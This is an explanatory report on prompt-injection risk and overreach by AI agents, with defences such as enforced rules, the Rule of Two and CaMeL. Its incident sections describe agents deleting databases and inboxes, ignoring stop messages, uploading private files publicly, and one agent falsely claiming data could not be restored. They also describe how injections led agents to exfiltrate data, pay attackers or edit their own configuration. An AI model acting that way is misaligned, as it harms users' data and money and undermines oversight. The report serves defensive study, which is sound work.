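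Opus 5 with auto mode had no failures in 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%. The ten attempts in each scenario do not amount to 1,290 independent trials, because failures cluster by scenario. Adding the zeros for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 does not help either, because those models faced the same 129 scenarios. The sample is also too small to show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode. Opus 4.8 failed in one of 129 scenarios, and if Opus 5 had that same true rate, a test of this size would still find no failures 37% of the time.

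A statistical upper limit on the failure rate doesn't cover future attacks, which are the larger source of uncertainty. When Opus 4.5 resisted every desktop attack, the upper limit on its failure rate against that attacker was about 19%, if the test had 14 scenarios. A stronger attacker then succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios.

OpenAI bases its statement on a comparison between prompt injection and scams or social engineering rather than on test results. People have learned to resist scams better without ever eliminating them. A con artist can always invent a new story, and an agent that reads strangers' messages has to believe some of what they say. The NCSC's point that a language model has no separate slot for data supports the same conclusion. Even perfect test scores would not refute this argument, but it also gives no estimate of how often attacks will succeed. That rate could become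 low enough to tolerate, just as a bank can tolerate small losses from fraud even though fraud never ends.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI says no one will rule out every attack, while the Opus 5 result measures how rare successful attacks have become on one surface. A fall from 81 broken scenarios to one or none is a large practical improvement for someone deciding whether to let an assistant read web pages. But someone deciding whether the assistant may move money without any other check needs to know whether a determined thief can find an attack that still works, and a test with ten attempts per scenario can't show that.

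A public competition with auto mode on and prizes large enough to attract the best attackers would provide much stronger evidence. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results from a live bounty programme in which participants attacked its newest model directly. It was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

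## Agents that handle money, email and code

If the office assistant fails once in a thousand tasks, the company might lose a file that it can restore in a minute, or a payment that it will never get back. The failure rate is the same in both cases. To compare them, the company has to account for how often the assistant faces the risk and what each failure costs:

expected loss = exposures × success rate × loss per success

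An exposure is one opportunity for the failure, such as the agent reading one malicious email. The success rate is the share of exposures in which the attack succeeds with the product's defences switched on.

### Two hundred successes a day

Suppose a provider runs an email assistant for a million users. Each user receives 200 emails a day from outside, 1 in 5,000 of those emails contains a prompt injection, and 0.5% of the injections succeed. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The calculation has three steps:

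1. A million users receive 200 million outside emails a day.
2. One in 5,000 is malicious, which makes 40,000.
3. Of those 40,000, 0.5% succeed, which makes 200.

An assistant that resists 99.5% of attacks would still fail 200 times a day. The average user would receive a malicious email every 25 days, and about 7% of users would suffer at least one successful attack in a year.

The daily cost depends on what the attacker gets each time:

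| Loss per success | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|
| $3, a small fraudulent fee | $600 |
| $500, a gift card or refund | $100,000 |
| $10,000, a diverted invoice | $2 million |

The expected loss is proportional to each of the assumed values. If the developer makes the assistant ten times harder to hijack and attackers respond by sending ten times as many emails, the expected loss doesn't change. Email costs very little to send, so the developer can't count on the number of malicious emails staying low.

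The expected loss is also only an average. If the 40,000 malicious emails succeed or fail independently, the number of successes will be between about 170 and 230 on 95% of days. But the users share one model, so an email that works on one user may work on many. Suppose attackers write 200 different emails and send each to 200 users, and each email works on all its recipients or on none. The average is still 200 successes a day, but no email succeeds on 37% of days, and at least 400 users are hit on 26% of days. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, because users' inboxes and requests differ. A provider that plans only for the average could be badly unprepared for a single email that works on every recipient.

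### Speed, reversibility and reach

The loss per success has its own components. In simplified form:

loss per success = actions completed × loss per action × share nobody can recover

The number of actions depends on how fast the agent works and how soon someone stops it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that rate, about 466 a second. Someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files. A single command can delete an entire database, which leaves no time to intervene.

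Backups reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Dropbox still had copies, so the lasting damage was small.

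In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before the premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to recut the whole season, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

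The agent's role in that case is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Either way, a working backup would have saved months of work.

Reach is the range of data, accounts and people that one failure can affect. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw that an email assistant's maker has since fixed. When a user asked only for a summary of recent mail, a single malicious email could make the assistant send an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information.

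### Websites that charge agents a fee

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two groups of websites with hidden instructions for AI agents. One site poses as documentation for a software library. Text that human visitors can't see tells agents to buy a $3 developer licence to fix an error. The site accepts cards and cryptocurrency, and Zscaler traced it to an account with ten code repositories that link to similar sites.

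The low price may be deliberate. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 may be small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limits. If so, a cap on each payment would not stop the scam.

Zscaler built a test agent with tools for browsing and paying, then ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test took place in a sandbox with no real money, and Zscaler set no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. Zscaler doesn't report how often each model paid over repeated runs, so the share of models that paid, four in 26, can't serve as the success rate in the formula.

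The test doesn't show that any agent has lost money to these sites either. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier scams. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but nothing in Zscaler's report supports that.

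The other group of hidden instructions was on a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site as genuine in at least one version of the test. None did when Zscaler also gave them the official site.

### A transfer of two cents

Anyone who sends money to a bank customer can write a transfer description that an AI assistant may later read, so a stranger's text can reach the assistant without the customer opening an email or visiting a website. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) demonstrated this problem at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, where their security company, Blue41, was testing the assistant.

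A transfer of €0.02 carried a prompt injection in its description. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the description and produced a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message is more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appears in the bank's app and can mention real transactions.

Bunq already had guardrails. Vissers and Van hamme report that a detector flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful injection was hard to tell from ordinary transaction text. The bank has since fixed the problem, and Blue41 checked the fix.

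The demonstration took place under controlled conditions, and Vissers and Van hamme report no real victim and no success rate. The assistant didn't move any money itself, so a thief would still have needed the customer to fall for the message. The researchers' company sells protection for AI agents, although bunq's decision to change its product suggests that the flaw was real.

The example shows how cheap exposures can be. At €0.02 per payment, a thief could put text into the transaction histories of 10,000 customers for €200, unless the bank noticed the pattern first.

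### Overcharging and mistaken transfers

A dishonest seller can also take an agent's money without hiding any instructions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 models spend a client's money, using 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions for which the agents buy live data. The authors work for BlockRun, an agent payments company.

Three of the 12 models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks, and nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. Two ordinary commercial tricks, charging twice for the same thing and quoting more than the list price, accounted for 79% of the scams that worked. A filter for planted instructions would not catch an inflated quote, because the quote contains no such instructions.

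Chen and colleagues also estimated that the agents wasted between $21.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) and $70.8 (GPT-6 Luna) of each $100. The estimate counts the full cost of every failed payment task and part of the cost of any research question the model answered incompletely, so a model can have a high figure without any theft or cheating.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a real attack in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, passed a hidden transfer instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

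In another case, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent its entire holding of some 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000, roughly 1,400 times the amount requested. Reports described this as an error, not an attack. A cap on payments would have limited the loss whatever the cause.

Banks may not refund a customer for an AI agent's mistaken purchase. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold the customer responsible for a purchase by an authorised agent. According to the article, American Express is currently the only credit card provider that covers mistaken purchases by AI. The share of losses that can't be recovered therefore depends on the payment method as well as the agent.

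### Why an inbox is both source and sink

The office assistant's inbox is both a source and a sink, because strangers can write to it and the agent can send mail from it. Meta explains this combination with a hypothetical agent called Email-Bot. An attacker's email could make Email-Bot reveal private messages, or send the user's friends phishing emails from an address they trust.

An attacker who controls an inbox can also get into other accounts, because many services send login links and password resets by email. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Zenity Labs, in a laboratory demonstration, attacked a browser agent with access to Gmail and used it to take over other accounts. One of the affected services was Claude.ai, and an account there may in turn have access to Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

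Consumers give agents access to email more often than to financial accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a report by the company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to email and 20% to financial accounts.

### An email that worked half the time

OpenAI describes an attack that worked 50% of the time in testing. It was an email about a company restructuring, written to look like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. The email was designed to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside site, under the pretense of a routine compliance step.

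At a 50% success rate, the 40,000 emails in the million-user example would succeed 20,000 times a day instead of 200. But OpenAI measured that rate with one particular request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might help. An agent with that task has good reason to follow up on whatever an email suggests. The rate might be much lower for a user who wanted a short summary. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of trials.

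In most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about, the model refuses to send information from the conversation to a third party. For the remaining cases, OpenAI has a separate check that detects these transfers and either blocks them or asks the user whether to allow them.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Security showed that one email from outside the company could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker. The attack worked without the employee clicking on anything, as long as Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question.

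Several defences failed in the same attack. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed the email, which resembled normal business correspondence. A filter on links in Copilot's answers and a browser rule limiting which addresses could supply content also failed to stop the data from leaking. The browser rule was fixed code and worked as written, but its list of approved addresses was too permissive.

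Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Customers didn't have to do anything, which also means they had all depended on the same defences. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and an attacker could have sent an email that exploited the flaw to any of them.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These severity scores don't measure how often attackers have exploited the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA lists no exploitation,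 but it rates the attack as automatable and its potential technical impact as total.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. The only known theft was a demonstration by researchers, and there were no known losses, although the expected loss before the fix could have been very large.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar attack, called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a user's Gmail and browse the web. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real victims. The stolen data would have left from the servers that run the research agent, not from the user's computer, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed the theft.

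### A warning that came too late

A defence can detect an attack and still fail to prevent it. TechRadar reported in October 2026 that Salt Labs had tested Manus, an AI agent, while it was connected to Gmail. The researchers first sent an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus started to follow it, but a security check detected the danger and interrupted the agent.

The researchers then sent a disguised version, and this time Manus ran their code on a server before warning the user. The code was a harmless test, but if it had deleted files or copied a password, the warning would have helped only with the clean-up. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

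A filter's detection rate may not show whether its warnings come before or after the agent acts. If a filter flags 95% of attacks but half of its warnings come after the action, it prevents only 47.5% of them. Late warnings still have some value when the damage is reversible. For example, a company can change a stolen password if the thief hasn't used it yet.

### One phishing email for two readers

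Criminals as well as researchers now write emails aimed at AI assistants. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign that targets both the recipient and the assistant that summarises their inbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence, which helped it pass sender-reputation filters.

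The email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had overlooked the email would go back and open it. The assistant needs permission only to write a summary because, as in the bunq demonstration, the person takes the harmful action.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email much like the one in the office assistant example. Its hidden text instructed the assistant to add to its summary an urgent task asking an employee to change a supplier's payment details. Requiring the clerk's approval offers less protection here because the clerk decides based on a summary that the attacker has already influenced.

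Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no confirmed losses from it. The sample is good evidence that attackers consider assistants worth targeting, but not of how often the attacks succeed.

### Code that strangers can write

A coding agent reads a lot of text written by people its user doesn't know. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or propose a code change on a typical public repository. Anyone can also publish a package of reusable code, with documentation that an agent may read when installing it. Strangers' text also reaches the agent through error messages and code comments. The agent's developer can't simply exclude all of this text, because the agent has to read a bug report to fix the bug.

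A coding agent that follows a stranger's instruction can run it as a command, whereas a misled chatbot gives a wrong answer. The command runs with the agent's permissions, which are often those of the developer who started it. It might read passwords and access keys, alter other projects, or install a program that keeps running after the conversation ends. The attacker then controls part of the system directly and no longer needs to influence the model.

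The damage can also spread to other people. If an agent adds malicious code to a package, anyone who installs the next version may run it.

Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, collects flaws of this kind that Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Two of them show how much the loss per success can vary:

- Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could display diagrams in a way that sent data to an attacker without the user noticing. The official entry for this flaw is CVE-2025-54132.
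- Amp, another coding agent, could change its own configuration after an injection, and the attacker could then run any command on the developer's computer. Amp's developers fixed this flaw.

The Cursor flaw let an attacker steal information the agent could access. The Amp flaw was potentially worse because an attacker who can run any command can also change or delete data. The Amp flaw also shows that a safety setting offers little protection if the agent can edit it.

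The same list includes mistakes in rules that ordinary software enforced. An Anthropic tool that gives agents access to files checked the permitted folders incorrectly, and OpenAI's Codex allowed too broad a list of web addresses. Rehberger's demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but they don't establish that criminals used them.

### Deleted databases and inboxes

An agent can overreach without receiving a malicious email, so any task can go wrong this way. If a million users each give an agent 20 tasks a day and overreach causes serious damage in one task in 100,000, the provider will again have 200 failures a day, which better injection filters would not prevent.

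In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live production database. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing, relying on the model's training to follow a user's instructions. The agent also claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

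An instruction failed in much the same way in February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it not to act without confirmation. Penligent's *Meta AI Alignment Director’s OpenClaw Email Deletion Incident*, which cites Business Insider, says OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk and ignored her messages to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

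Yue expected a confirmation step to protect her emails, but she had only asked the agent for it in words. The software didn't require confirmation, so the agent could delete emails without her approval. Her messages telling it to stop were also only text for the model to process. Ending the program on her computer worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Yue had first tested the agent on a smaller inbox, where it worked well. In PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, she calls trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake" and attributes the failure to the amount of data in it. That explanation is plausible, because agent software condenses long conversations to save space and can drop an early instruction when it does. The incident is also an example of a test whose inputs differed from those in deployment.

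Better models have not eliminated these accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test database. Backups saved only some of the data. The command would have been harmless on a test copy, so a filter checking only the command might have had no reason to block it. Antipov notes that the developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions. The same mistake would have done very little damage if the agent had had access only to the test database.

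Tom's Hardware also describes an April 2026 incident in which a Claude agent deleted a storage volume to get past an obstacle. The volume held a company's entire database, and the deletion took nine seconds. That agent was overeager, whereas Opus 5 had misidentified the database in July. A warning about which database is which could have prevented the July accident but might not have prevented the April deletion.

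Overreach can expose data as well as destroy it. *Holding Agents Accountable* describes an OpenAI agent in training that had to work with local files. When its collaborators couldn't open a workbook, the agent uploaded it to a public file-hosting service and obtained a public download link. Deleting the upload wouldn't remove any copies other people had already made.

### How many losses are confirmed

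Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims in May 2026. Darktrace sells email security and has an interest in making the threat sound large, which makes the low number more credible. Demonstrations are much more common. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

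Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage with no attacker present. Cyera sells data protection, so it may benefit from a high count, and others might define a case differently. Even so, the gap between 188 cases and a handful of attacks suggests that overreach by agents has caused more of the known incidents so far.

Part of that difference may exist because some failures are easier to notice. The owner of a deleted database usually notices within minutes and often posts about it. Someone whose assistant has sent an email to a thief may never find out, and a company that does may prefer not to disclose it. Researchers also look for injections systematically and usually report them before criminals use them, so the number of known victims could stay low until attackers take more interest.

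Neither count is enough to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many malicious emails or ordinary tasks the agents handled without a failure. Providers could estimate those totals from their own records. Even without those totals, a company can use the formula with its own number of tasks, a failure rate from tests and the largest loss its agent's permissions allow.

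## Rules enforced outside the model

A company can use enforced rules to reduce the largest loss its agent's permissions allow, without changing the model. An enforced rule is a limit that ordinary software applies to every action, whatever the model outputs. As long as the software works, such a rule makes a defined kind of payment impossible, whereas training and filters only make a bad payment less likely.

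### What makes a rule enforced

The payment service enforces a list of approved suppliers, so it rejects any payment to the stranger's new account, even if the stranger's invoice misleads the model into requesting one every time. Without the list, the stranger would be paid as often as the invoice misled the model.

This holds only if the agent can't avoid the check or change the list. An assistant that can also log in to the bank's website could pay from there, and one that can edit the supplier register could add the stranger and then pay.

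Developers can test such a rule without finding a skilled attacker. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test on AgentDojo that inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if the attack had already persuaded the model. This sets q to 1, so the outcome depends mainly on the enforcement software and hardly at all on the model's resistance to persuasion.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends escalation. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically. It also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment cap inside the payment service still works if someone steals the assistant's credentials, but one in the assistant's own software might not.

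### Privileges, caps and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one resource. An operator also needs separate ways to stop the agent and to revoke its access. Ending a task may leave its credential valid, and revoking the credential doesn't stop work already in progress.

The table shows what some common rules would do for the office assistant.

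| Rule | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved supplier accounts | Payments to unknown accounts | An inflated invoice from an approved supplier |
| Cap of $5,000 per payment | Any larger payment | Many smaller ones |
| Cap of $20,000 per day | Losing more than that in a day | Losing that much every day |
| List of approved email recipients | Sending documents to strangers | Sending the wrong document to an approved recipient |
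| Read-only access to the code | Changes to code the company runs | Reading a password stored in the code |
| Sandbox without network access | Uploading files from inside it | Deleting files inside it |

A daily cap limits the loss without anyone having to estimate a failure rate. If the company takes three days to notice a fraud, it can lose at most $60,000 through the payment tool, even if the agent tries to pay every malicious invoice.

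Sandboxes complement these limits. Researchers at UT Austin compare four protections against an attack that tries to read a developer's secret key and upload it. Restoring an earlier version of the files doesn't help, and a permission prompt helps only if the developer reads it. Limits on file access stop the agent from reading the key, and limits on network access stop the upload. But sandboxes are software and can fail. OpenAI's sandboxes failed to contain its agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

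### Signed payment mandates

A list of approved accounts suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but a shopping agent often has to pay sellers it has never dealt with. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, instead uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what the user authorised. The user can sign for a particular basket of goods at a particular price or, if they will be away when the purchase is made, sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price.

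The signature depends on the whole record, so changing the amount or the payee makes it invalid, and anyone with the matching public key can detect the change. As long as the agent can't use the signing key, an injection can't alter a payment after the user has signed it.

The assistant could still copy the stranger's account number into a mandate, and the clerk could sign it. The signature would be valid and the stranger would get paid. The signature proves that the clerk approved the account number, but not that the number belongs to the supplier.

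### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other rules restrict combinations of abilities. UT Austin takes its test for data theft from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison directs the warning especially at users who connect tools from different makers. Vendors have usually responded to attacks on their own products by closing the outward channel, but they can't do this for a combination a user assembled. A single tool can also supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read bug reports from strangers, access private repositories and publish proposed changes.

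Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes making payments and deleting files, so the rule covers payment fraud, which the trifecta leaves out. The office assistant has all three properties. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by denying it access to the inbox and the payment system, or C by letting it prepare payments but requiring a person to release them.

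An agent can switch from one permitted pair of properties to another within a session if the switch breaks the path from untrusted input to harmful action. For example, it could research suppliers on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable form of validation.

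Meta describes the resulting reduction in severity as deterministic, but that holds only if software actually removes the property. An agent restricted to trusted senders regains property A if one of them forwards a malicious invoice. Meta also notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent with properties B and C can delete a production database by mistake without reading any untrusted input.

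### Safe Url and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI assumes that some attempts to manipulate its agents will succeed, and designs the agents to limit the effects. One example is Safe Url, which guards against an agent leaking data through the web addresses it loads. A website's owner can see every address that visitors request, so if an agent requests an address containing a user's private data, the owner receives that data.

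A list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough, because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the alternative:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records public web addresses.
2. Before an agent loads an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index.
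3. If it is, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

An address containing the office assistant's confidential documents would be very unlikely to appear in the index. The check doesn't depend on whether the model treats the page that supplied the address as trustworthy. OpenAI's claim covers only quiet leaks through the address itself, not whether the pages an agent loads are truthful or free of malicious instructions.

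ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting browsing to cached pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It also disables agent mode and deep research, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. Even then, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, since connected apps may provide another route. An injection in an uploaded file can also still make an answer wrong.

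Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomes the setting because its limits don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

### How CaMeL pays an invoice

All these rules limit individual tools. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", controls how information moves through a whole task. Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, introduced it in 2025. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text.

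For the clerk's request to pay this month's invoices, the planning model might write a program like this:

```
invoices = search_inbox("invoices from this month")
for invoice in invoices:
    bill = ask_reader(invoice, "account number and amount")
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of the system. Applied to the invoices, they work as follows:

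1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any invoices, so the stranger's line cannot influence the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It searches the inbox and attaches labels to each invoice that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The reading model extracts the account number and amount from each invoice. It has no tools. If the stranger's line misleads it, it returns the stranger's account number, but it can't make a payment or send instructions to the planning model.
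4. The interpreter gives the extracted values the labels of the invoice they came from.
5. Before each payment, a policy written in ordinary code examines the account number, the amount and their labels. The company's policy might accept an account number from an email only if it matches the supplier register. The stranger's number doesn't match, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the clerk.

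The labels fix a weakness in Willison's original design. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Without steps 4 and 5, the program would run as planned and pay the stranger.

The company still has to choose a policy. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would stop the office assistant from paying any invoice, because the amounts come from emails. The company would have to accept untrusted amounts and cap them.

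### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly and the labels are right. Under those conditions, two things hold for every possible invoice:

- Text in an invoice cannot make the assistant call a tool outside the plan.
- No tool call runs if the policy rejects its arguments or their labels.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the amount on an invoice is correct, that a summary is accurate, or that the plan is sensible. The planning model could misread the request and overreach by writing a program that pays last month's invoices again.

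*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with policy checking on, but with checking off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Two further attacks got past the separation between the models, in a task where the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely.

Debenedetti and colleagues also recorded two successful injections in their own evaluation. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes one of them to AgentDojo's scoring, which counted an accurate quotation from a hotel review as a success for the attacker. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment that a document specified. Debenedetti and colleagues do not count this among the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

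This is very close to the clerk's situation. Labels record that an account number came from an invoice, but the clerk wanted the assistant to take payment details from invoices. Other systems that track information this way had trouble with the same cases, which suggests a limit of the approach rather than a mistake in CaMeL. The supplier register solves the office assistant's problem only because it supplies a fact that isn't in the invoice.

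### The cost in completed tasks

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The average conceals large differences between models. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's completion rates for two of them:

| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
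|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |

Across these environments, one of 963 attack trials succeeded with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini. TACIT, a competing system, completed 64% of the travel tasks with the same Gemini model, so the tasks themselves don't explain why CaMeL completed only 1.4%.

Other researchers have measured a much larger loss in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks with no attack present. The SecureClaw system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks with no attack present.

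Developers of rival systems ran both tests, and the SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup. CaMeL's results also depend on how well a developer documents the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out the format, so Debenedetti and colleagues added it. A test without it would underestimate CaMeL's performance. The loss in performance therefore depends heavily on the model and the setup, and a company would have to measure it on its own tasks.

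### What later designs changed

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so a plan can fail after half the invoices have been paid. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then tests rules about the order of events. A rule for the office assistant could be:

A[¬pay U confirm]

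This means the assistant makes no payment on any path until the clerk has confirmed. If a path breaks the rule, the software sends that path back to the planning model so it can repair the program. The map allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as an account number, can only be checked when the program runs.

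Fixed plans are harder to use on a desktop, where the agent can't predict which windows will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write branches for different situations in advance. An attacker can't add a new action, but false content on the screen can still steer the agent into the wrong planned branch. Having two models check the screen didn't fully prevent this, because some manipulated images deceived both. The check also raised extra token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times the undefended agent's total.

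*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem with COBRA, which checks the requests an agent sends to websites and tools. The paper leaves open how COBRA could judge the meaning of free text or detect harmful effects of a valid request. For the office assistant, such a check could compare an account number with a list, but it couldn't verify that the goods on an invoice had arrived.

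Some newer designs give up less usefulness. In tests without attacks, *Kairos* completed 84.6% of tasks with one model, compared with 87.0% for the undefended agent. It can hold back an action's effects while the agent continues working. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, but those with two or more kept only 62%. An agent that has to work around several blocked steps may therefore lose much more usefulness than average.

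### Where the guarantee ends

Enforcement only guarantees that a policy is applied as written, and the policy itself can be wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison is wary of this because he still finds access policies hard to get right after two decades in application security. Several products in his collection of incidents had lists of approved addresses that were too permissive, as did Microsoft's browser rule in EchoLeak.

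An action can be within an agent's limits and still be unauthorised. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A spending cap can't detect this, but a rule that limits the agent to paying existing invoices could, if the payment service requires a matching purchase order.

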